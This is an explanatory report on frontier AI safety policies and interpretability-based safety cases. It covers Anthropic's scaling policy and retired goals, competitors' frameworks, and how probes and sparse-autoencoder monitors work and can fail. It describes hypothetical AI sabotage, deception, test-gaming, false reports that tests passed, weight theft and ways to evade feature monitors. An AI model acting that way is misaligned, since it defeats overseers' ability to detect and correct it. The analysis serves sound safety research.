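Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy kept the affirmative case for AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. (Despite its number, AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security.) To show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels, Anthropic would describe, "as relevant", evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, mitigations such as monitoring, and its overall reasoning. Anthropic expected to require another affirmative case and at least ASL-4 security for the next threshold, AI R&D-5.

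Unlike the 2023 sketch, the 2025 requirement did not mention interpretability, and evidence about alignment could come from any method. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to show that its models would not attempt sabotage, but in 2025 it had to show only that the risk from such attempts was acceptable. It could do that even for a model whose goals were in doubt, provided the model was too weak to succeed or the monitoring was good enough. This standard is more realistic, and it makes evidence from inside the model less necessary.

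Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed AI R&D-4, so it was never formally required to make the affirmative case. However, its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 covered much of the same material.

### From safety levels to arguments

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February 2026 because three problems had together made the old structure unworkable. The first was that it could not clearly tell whether models had crossed thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The second problem was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade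 governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and governments were prioritizing competitiveness.

Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements of its scaling policy alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which has judged its own top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

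The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also stopped trying to list the controls future models would need, an approach it had found "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk, and which people or systems the argument should cover.

At the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, a developer should argue strongly that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. While this risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rely heavily on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to need some combination of restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence about the systems' ability and propensity to carry out sabotage.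 Interpretability becomes important mainly at this later stage, when the developer can no longer rely on the model being too weak.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that it doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment, which draws partly on interpretability. A weak interpretability result would therefore weaken one of the four supports for this claim, and the other claims, including those about monitoring, could still hold.

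### What the current policy asks at its top threshold

Automated R&D is the most demanding threshold in version 3.4 of the policy. The table lists Anthropic's plans for that stage alongside its recommendations for all frontier developers.

| Subject | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every frontier developer argue |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and theft | Complete ambitious security research projects, and build internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounty programme do. | No user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the weights. This probably requires RAND's security level 4, the second highest. |
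| Insiders | Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. | Even malicious employees with the most access get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should bind the chief executive too. |
| The model's own behaviour | Carry out systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". | Nobody has trained the models, deliberately or inadvertently, to have dangerous goals, or the models are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. The analysis should meet "very high evidentiary standards". |
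| Outside scrutiny | Publish Risk Reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. | No separate recommendation at this threshold. |

Interpretability appears only in the column of plans, which Anthropic describes as an overview that adds nothing to commitments it has made elsewhere. Anthropic has not defined the word "meaningfully" or named an interpretability finding that would stop a release. If researchers found signs of deception inside a model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide what to do.

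The recommendation is for better evidence, with no method specified. Anthropic says the standard is high because, by this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be very good at deception. A developer should therefore consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Interpretability results aren't automatically protected from this, because a misaligned model could tamper with them if the developer uses its own models to label features or write the code for probes.

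Anthropic expects to continually meet its own recommendations for misalignment in high-stakes settings, but it does not guarantee this because its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. At the automated R&D threshold, it says only that it expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks and that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

### The interpretability goal that Anthropic retired

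Anthropic set out a similar plan to incorporate interpretability, in more detail, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public targets introduced with the February 2026 rewrite. The targets are not binding, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly. One target, set on February 19 with a deadline of October 1, was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

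According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former targets, the company would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is a sensible test of the method's value, because a reviewer learns little beyond what the transcripts show from a probe that flags only conversations that already look suspicious. The company would also thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments, probably by running its assessment on model organisms whose faults were designed to be hard to catch.

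Anthropic also aimed to complete the assessment before publicly deploying any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, let staff start using a new internal model before the assessment was complete.

Anthropic was moderately confident of achieving the parts of the goal that involved interpretability and highly confident of achieving the rest. It warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. It had also done only a few limited red-teaming exercises, which it did not consider thorough.

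On October 19, 2026, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". Its account of the results was mixed:

| Part of the goal | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | It did so. |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the Constitution | It ran the check, which found nothing that its other reviews were not already catching. It stopped running the check routinely, and a recent repeat again flagged nothing. |
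| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests reveal | Interpretability has become an important part of its assessments, and evidence from it features in all recent system cards. |
| Thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments | It did this with model organisms and published the findings in Risk Reports, but less extensively than it had intended. |

The account shows that Anthropic used interpretability, but the goal was for interpretability to add something to the assessments. There are signs that it sometimes did. For example, internal readouts linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, and such readouts can pick up something that a transcript may leave out. But Anthropic gave no overall comparison of its assessments with and without interpretability.

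Anthropic made such a comparison for another goal that it closed on the same day, which was to make its internal red-teaming at least as good as its bug bounty. It tested both on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, and its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. An equivalent test for interpretability would compare how many faults two teams found in several model organisms, one team using only transcripts and the other using transcripts and activations. Without a comparison like this, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic achieved this part of the goal.

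In the October version of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, and promised to publish more of its thinking. This explanation is consistent with its earlier promise not to weaken goals simply because it could not achieve them, though one part of the alignment goal had fallen short and Anthropic set no replacement. The only part it promised to continue, at a minimum, was updating the public Constitution.

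The roadmap also lists what Anthropic expects to have in place by the time it reaches automated R&D, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. The list includes consistent, systematic alignment audits but doesn't mention interpretability. Zinner reported that the company declared the automated R&D threshold met three weeks after retiring the goal. At that point, the company had a general plan in its policy to use interpretability but no current target for how much the method should contribute.

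### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's top level is Critical. Under its 2025 framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because it applies regardless of what OpenAI's competitors do. But OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

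OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment. Once a model is dangerous enough in some other respect, misalignment is one of the threats that OpenAI's safeguards must address. A Critical rating for cyberattacks, like the one it gave Astra in September 2026, therefore doesn't by itself require OpenAI to describe the model's goals.

Google DeepMind does have misalignment levels, and its approach to them depends on whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. For a model beginning to show the relevant reasoning abilities, it proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. For a model that could reason effectively in ways the monitor could not follow, it said further mitigations might be necessary and were still being researched. Interpretability would be an obvious candidate for these mitigations, but Google DeepMind did not require it. For its other critical levels, it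 reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model externally. In September 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced AI research levels.

Neither company requires interpretability evidence before going ahead. Google DeepMind's proposed monitor comes closest, but it checks only what the model writes. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has a policy that includes a plan to use mechanistic interpretability at its top threshold, although the policy does not make a release depend on the results.

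### The dispute over the pause commitment

Anthropic's most disputed change in February 2026 was to drop its commitment to pause on its own. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would also leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when it measured how much risk its own model added. A catastrophic risk from those models would not make the same risk from Anthropic's acceptable.

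The commitment had already weakened by March 2025. A footnote in version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

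By 2026 Anthropic regarded the whole matter as a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The current policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do:

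- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the automated R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it can.
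- If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

The conditions for a mandatory delay will rarely hold. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the second commitment. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily. If it goes ahead partly because its models add little to a risk that other developers already impose, it must explain that reasoning. If the reasoning plays a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

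Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He granted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. GovAI adds, in Anthropic's favour, that the company did not lower any of its existing protections when it dropped the pause commitment.

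Karnofsky's description fits the 2025 footnote well but the 2023 text less well. The 2023 exception covered a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, which is a far narrower case than competitors declining to make similar promises. Readers therefore had good reason to take the original commitment as nearly unconditional.

Critics see the change as part of a pattern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the lost commitment, Anthropic's heavy spending on accelerating AI research, its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Critics also object that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it just as it becomes hard to keep. Amodei replied with his own list of sacrifices the company had made, including strict biological filters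 and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The disagreement is largely about whether a pause by one company would make the world safer. Anthropic's argument is strong if competitors would carry on with weaker protections, but much weaker if they would slow down too or if a pause would prompt governments to act. The old commitment was also useful even without a pause. Anthropic credits the earlier policy with making it develop its ASL-3 classifiers, because it could not launch certain models without them. A similar rule at the top level would have pushed it to research affirmative evidence, including interpretability. But the rule would also have given Anthropic a strong incentive to declare weak evidence sufficient, and the company's remark that it could have made ASL-4 easy to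 meet shows that it saw this danger.

Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that required it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he considered six weeks substantial given how closely the leading companies compete. In a letter to investors described in Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), Anthropic's founders acknowledged that developing AI safely might require slowing the growth of its capabilities. The delay counts against the view that Anthropic will never give up ground to its competitors. Under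 the 2023 policy, though, a pause would have lasted until the company met requirements it had already published, whereas this time it set the standard and the date itself.

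## Building a safety argument from evidence inside the model

Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't explain how a finding about a model's activations would support a decision to release the model. Older safety-critical industries set out such reasoning in a safety case. In 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case that relied mainly on evidence from inside the model.

### The parts of a safety case

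A safety case is meant to show, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model will not sabotage the safety research we give it". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

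The top claim is usually too broad to test, so the writers divide it into subclaims. One subclaim might be that a probe would detect an intention to sabotage, and another that staff would respond to the alarm in time. The evidence for the first might be the probe's results on models trained to commit sabotage. The case would then also depend on the assumption that the model under review represents such an intention in the same way as those models. Reviewers search the case for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that a step holds.

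*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and others adopted them later. In these industries, engineers start the case during design and maintain it until they decommission the system. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record the remaining risk, which a responsible person must accept or reject. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in trials. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for arguing mainly that the developer found nothing wrong at the time of release.

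An aircraft engineer can also say what each part is for. Nobody designs a neural network's abilities this way, and developers discover many of them only after training. Interpretability could then supply some of the missing knowledge.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes three arguments a developer can make about its model, namely that it is unable to cause harm, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Internal evidence could contribute to the control argument by providing an alarm, and to the trust argument by showing what the model is inclined to do.

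Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument. Its top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Its tests check only whether the model has these abilities, not whether severe harm requires them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers challenged that requirement. Stealth played no part when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, or when a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The reviewers also had to supply their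 own definition of "severe harm" before they could assess the claim, because Google DeepMind had not defined it.

### Blocking a release and clearing a model

Researchers can block a release by showing that a single mechanism inside the model produces dangerous behaviour on a single input. To clear the model, they have to argue that it contains no such mechanism, or that none would ever operate in use.

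Suppose a developer has found a feature that seems to represent hiding something from a reviewer, and runs its new coding model on 10,000 tasks. On one task, the feature activates while the model disables a security log and describes the change as tidying up. When researchers suppress the feature, the model describes the change honestly. This case is enough to stop the release, regardless of the results on the other 9,999 tasks.

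If the feature stays inactive in all 10,000 tasks, the developer must still show several things to clear the model: that no untested task would activate it, that the model has no other way of representing concealment, that the model cannot conceal things through a combination of features that each look harmless, and that the feature still means the same thing late in a long task. A single exception would disprove any of these claims.

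The same asymmetry appears in the probabilities, where a mediocre detector can be good enough to block a release but fall far short of what clearing a model requires. Suppose reviewers start with a 10 percent probability that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. Their method detects such goals 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of models without one. An alarm raises the probability to about 90 percent (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009)). If there is no alarm, the probability falls only to about 2.2 percent (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.891)). Lowering it to 0.1 percent would require a method that misses fewer than one in a hundred dangerous goals.

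Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a model must represent two inputs differently if a probe gives different readings for them, but that it may also distinguish inputs with the same reading, in some way the probe ignores. For example, a probe might give the same reading for a test of honesty and a test of weapons knowledge, although the model distinguishes them and behaves differently in each. Matching readings prove that a distinction is absent only if the probe loses none of the information in the activations it reads. In practice, a useful probe discards nearly all of that information, because its purpose is to reduce thousands of numbers to one that a person can understand.

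*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that behavioural tests alone cannot show that a model is safe either, if the model can recognise the tests. The paper concludes that interpretability is necessary for verification, but does not claim that it is enough.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he objects that people who hold this view judge behavioural tests by a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. He asks how researchers could know that they hadn't missed a deceptive mechanism, and whether they would need to understand 90 or 99.99 percent of the model. One reader suggested that anyone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part. Another replied that, as far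 as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

### Grosse's interpretability sketch

In November 2024 Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by the researcher Roger Grosse. The sketches are hypothetical arguments for deploying a model when its developer can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or sabotage its own evaluation. One relies on interpretability, another on limiting what a hostile model could do, and the third on showing that a stage of training did not make the model hostile. Grosse imagined the evidence, making optimistic assumptions about how the experiments would turn out, and stated that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

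In the interpretability sketch, the developer's first main claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation using it, or undermine the systems that oversee it, without setting off an alarm. The second is that the model cannot hide its abilities or motives during testing without being caught.

To build the alarm, the developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model to get a large dictionary of features. Researchers search the dictionary for concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which has shown no sign of being able to commit sabotage, labels all the features. The researchers also prompt or steer the main model into misaligned behaviour and note which features become active.

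The developer examines the candidate features by hand and sorts them by how alarming they are. A feature for deception is of *moderate concern*, because one instance is unlikely to do much harm, though frequent activity in some context might be a bad sign. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is of *high concern*. It should be active so rarely in harmless situations that any activity justifies ending the session. The developer monitors both kinds during all use of the model, inside and outside the company.

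| What the developer observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| A feature of moderate concern is active | Points this out to the user, and logs the context if the user has agreed |
| A feature of high concern is active | Ends the session and studies the transcript; if a privacy agreement prevents this, contacts the user |
| Features of high concern have been active more than a handful of times | Withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one |
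| The model has attempted a plan that would have been extremely harmful | Stops using that model and closely related ones, and tells the public |

The developer uses steering to guard against a model that hides its abilities or motives. It gives each test in two versions, one introduced as a pre-release test and the other as an unmonitored conversation with a real person. It then strengthens a feature related to truth so that the model acts as if the introduction were true. If the model scores no higher in the unmonitored version, it probably wasn't holding back in the pre-release version. The developer also sets up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and finds that the model never takes them, even when it believes it is unobserved.

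The developer then checks the method on model organisms. In three of these, features of concern are active every time the model misbehaves and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off prevents the misbehaviour. A red team that knows the method, but not which features the developer is watching, also tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection, and in Grosse's imagined results it always fails.

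### The premises, one by one

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any sabotage serious enough to matter involves reasoning that shows up as features in the model's activations.
2. The dictionary contains those features.
3. Researchers can find them in the dictionary and label them correctly.
4. Features of high concern are active in dangerous cases and almost never in harmless ones.
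5. The model cannot keep them inactive while it plans something harmful.
6. People respond to the alarm before the damage is done.
7. Steering can convince the model that nobody is watching.
8. The model organisms used to check all this resemble the faults that a real model might have.

If all eight are true, the model is very unlikely to get away with sabotage.

**Harmful reasoning shows up as features (1).** Grosse claims only that features detect what matters, not that they are the true units of a model's thought. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call such useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", and would require the developer to show that each is true enough for the decision. This simplification could fail if individually harmless features became dangerous as part of a circuit,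 a group of features that work together. Grosse says that the developer might then have to monitor circuits instead. The premise also leaves out harm that the model does not recognise as harm. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage, notes that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. If a model had persuaded itself that disabling a log was harmless, the probe might not detect the sabotage.

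**The dictionary is complete (2).** Grosse proposes calculating how much data the dictionary needs. The hardest case is probably a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained the model to show in response to a trigger, because it should take fewer examples to train than a natural fault. If a backdoor takes 500 examples and the dictionary learns a feature after seeing it 100 times, training the dictionary on a fifth of the model's data would be enough on average. If the two numbers were reversed, even all the data would be too little. Grosse thinks missing features are hard to deal with and that the real numbers might make this remedy impractical.

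**Researchers can find and label the features (3).** Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, another interpretability researcher, argued that high-concern features are the ones that ordinary data is least likely to reveal. By the definition of high concern, such a feature must be almost always inactive in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model. But a dictionary generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, and automatic labelling needs examples of the feature being active.

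Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways round this. Researchers could learn the features before safety training and hope that they still work afterwards. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could instruct it to behave badly, but a developer wants its model to refuse catastrophic actions even under instruction. Steering might produce the right activity, but he was unsure how features learned from a steered model would apply to an unsteered one. All these methods assume that a feature found in artificial conditions will also be active when the model chooses to act harmfully in real use. He thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Features of moderate concern, such as lying, are easier to find, because a model may lie while playing a dishonest car salesman, and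 the same feature might be active when it vouches for code that contains a backdoor.

The reply defending the sketch acknowledged that this was an open problem and suggested monitoring circuits or a combination of features, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan without any sign that the thoughts belong to a fictional character. This would reduce false alarms, but it doesn't solve Goldowsky-Dill's problem, because researchers would still have to find the feature for harmful intent.

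**The alarm is rarely false (4).** Grosse expects a feature for harmful plans to be active when a model writes about the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, and thinks it may be hard to tell this apart from a real plan. The withdrawal rule leaves little room for such errors. If people start ten million sessions a day and one session in a million sets off a false alarm, there will be ten false alarms on the first day, which is more than "a handful". The developer would then have to withdraw a harmless model or relax the rule, and relaxing the rule would make real sabotage easier to miss.

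**The model cannot suppress the features (5).** In the sketch, the developer never uses the features in training, so the model gets no signal about which ones to avoid. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could learn to evade them without such a signal, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. Researchers could begin testing it by asking a model to write a guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible. They could then check whether more capable models do this better. A developer could also weaken the premise by accident if it repeatedly retrained a model until the alarm stopped. This would select for versions that the alarm cannot detect, even if the developer never trained on the features directly.

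**People respond in time (6).** When the model is used inside the company, researchers can read the transcript and find out why a feature was active. When it is used outside the company, a promise of privacy may prevent them from doing so. Grosse thinks this limit may be acceptable, since sabotage of an AI developer and its oversight is mainly a danger in internal use. Ending the session automatically also helps, but it cannot undo actions the model took before the feature became active.

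**Steering convinces the model (7).** Strengthening a truth feature may produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong or behaves abnormally. Researchers may also fail to find a feature close enough to belief. Grosse points out that finding one would probably make other kinds of safety case possible too.

**The model organisms are realistic (8).** The case depends most on this premise, because researchers use model organisms to check most of the others. Grosse describes the contest with the red team as the final backstop for the whole case. But three successes out of three are weak evidence. If the faults in the three models were a random sample of all possible faults, a method that missed 63 percent of faults would catch all three about 5 percent of the time. A method would have to catch about 300 in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses no more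 than 1 percent. The sample wouldn't be random either, since researchers build the faults they can think of. It is also unclear what should count as success. If the developer loses one round, improves its method and wins every later round, the method may be better, or the developer may have fitted it to one team's style of fault.

The premises about labelling and realistic model organisms seem the weakest. A developer could strengthen many of the others with more data, better staffing or a looser alarm threshold, but it cannot easily produce a genuine example of the behaviour it wants to detect. Goldowsky-Dill mentioned the possibility of catching and studying the first model that schemes against its developer, but called this a risky game.

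### What changed with a real model

Anthropic's researchers worked on hypothetical safety cases like Grosse's for more than two years before writing about a model in use. The result was a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, published in 2025. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains how the work changed their approach. (Sam Bowman is one of the Anthropic researchers behind the report.)

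The researchers had expected to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of doing so, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. Any one of them would be enough to support the safety conclusion. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000. Using the same evidence for more than one argument reduces this benefit. If the same features were used to judge the model's intentions and to alert Anthropic to sabotage, one missing feature could undermine both arguments.

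According to Bowman, none of the three claims was strong enough for a real model. The claim about capability had become doubtful, because an unmonitored model could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The claim about intentions almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign goals that would emerge later, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that an unusual context would occasionally make a model abandon its normal character and behave harmfully. On control, he knew of no leading developer that had all the monitoring systems it would need.

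The team instead described nine representative pathways to catastrophe, each beginning with a critical action such as tampering with safety experiments or stealing the model's own weights. It assembled a few dozen small claims about the model and the company, then explained in a couple of pages per pathway why these claims together meant the risk was low. Interpretability could therefore support particular steps in the argument without having to show that the whole model was safe. The argument still depended on a universal claim, that ruling out those nine pathways meant ruling out sabotage more broadly. The team revised its list until it was reasonably confident of this, but a tenth pathway that nobody had thought of would undermine that conclusion.

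Much of the work had little to do with the model's internals. The report took about six months, and the team spent most of that time asking hundreds of people who would notice a strange action by the model, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The team found that two or three pathways depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. It also found that an interpretability method it had not been prioritising could greatly strengthen one part of the case. A hypothetical exercise would probably have missed both, because its author can assume that the permissions are correct and the method is ready. Anthropic called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" suggests a level of rigour that AI safety has not reached.

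### Narrower roles for internal evidence

Papers published in 2026 mostly give interpretability a smaller role than Grosse did. Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families, alongside test results, expert judgement and data from real use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have largely not tested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. It recommends treating interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

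In an example safety case, Feakins and colleagues use interpretability to support the claim that a developer has controlled the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. The evidence is that internal readouts showed awareness of being tested in less than a chosen percentage of cases. This makes the model's good behaviour in those tests more credible, though it doesn't show that the model is honest. Such a role may be more achievable for interpretability because the developer only needs to estimate how often something occurs in a known set of tests, rather than prove that it never occurs anywhere.

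*Telling FIBS* supports using probes as alarms. Its probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, and they cost far less to run than the leading ones. The paper strongly recommends probes for risky models, such as those with powerful hacking skills. An alarm only has to catch sabotage as it happens, so a probe can be useful as an alarm even if finding nothing before release proves little. But if a model becomes dangerous only when it adopts a malicious persona, probing it at other times may reveal nothing.

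Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose the most specific role. They would have a developer make a narrow claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of internal evidence in addition to ordinary refusal rates:

- A probe that recognises prompts where the model should refuse. It must score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing.
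- An experiment that identifies the parts of the model responsible for refusing. Disabling them must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, showing that the mechanism emerged during that training.

An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, without taking the weights out of it, and publish the result even if it could not reproduce the developer's findings. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

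Seth and Sankarapu require three kinds of evidence because any one of them could mislead. For instance, a developer might train its model to satisfy the probe without making it any safer. The scheme would make their example claim, which is about refusals, much easier to check. But they begin from a harder problem, which is that laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Researchers can look for the mechanism behind a refusal because it is something the model does, but they have no such starting point for a hidden objective that may not exist. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability cannot yet settle such questions on its own. They would rather have governments narrow the claims developers must prove than accept weaker proof if verifiers turn out to be unable to reproduce internal evidence reliably.

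## What each interpretability method can show

Suppose a coding agent tells a user that every test passed when two failed. The transcript shows that the report was false, but a reviewer also wants to know whether the agent misread the test log or knew the report was false, since only a lie is evidence that the model tends to deceive. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, circuit tracing and tools that put activations into words can all help the reviewer find out. But they provide different kinds of evidence, and a good result from one may not settle whether the agent knew.

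### Information that is present and information that is used

The agent has just read the test log, so its activations probably contain the fact that two tests failed. To find out whether that fact affected the report, researchers have to change the pattern that represents it and see whether the report changes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims into three levels. At the first, association, researchers only observe the model and can conclude that an activation pattern and a behaviour occur together. At the second, intervention, they change the pattern and measure the effect. At the third, counterfactual, they make a claim about how a particular event would have gone under different conditions, such as that this agent would have reported the failures if it had expected the user to read the log. Changing activations doesn't fully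 establish a counterfactual claim, because researchers also need a model of how the rest of the original case would have unfolded. The paper argues that most claims the field calls "counterfactual" are actually about interventions.

A model may not use a property even when a probe can read it from the model's activations almost perfectly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text. In each, a probe could read the property under study from every layer with an accuracy of at least 0.999. Intervening on a single direction in the activations had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in one model, Chameleon-7B, but no significant effect in the other, BAGEL. The probe results alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

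A probe's direction also doesn't reliably show which features a model relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements down into sparse autoencoder features. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features closest to the probe's direction.

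### Linear probes

To build a probe for the coding agent, researchers might collect 1,000 reports in which an agent knowingly misstates a test result and 1,000 accurate ones. They then take four steps:

1. Run each example through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, for one token (a word or part of a word) or for every token of the report.
2. Fit a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups.
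3. Check the result on examples they did not use for fitting.
4. Set an alarm threshold, usually by deciding what share of harmless examples they are willing to flag.

The probe's score for a list of activations **h** is

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

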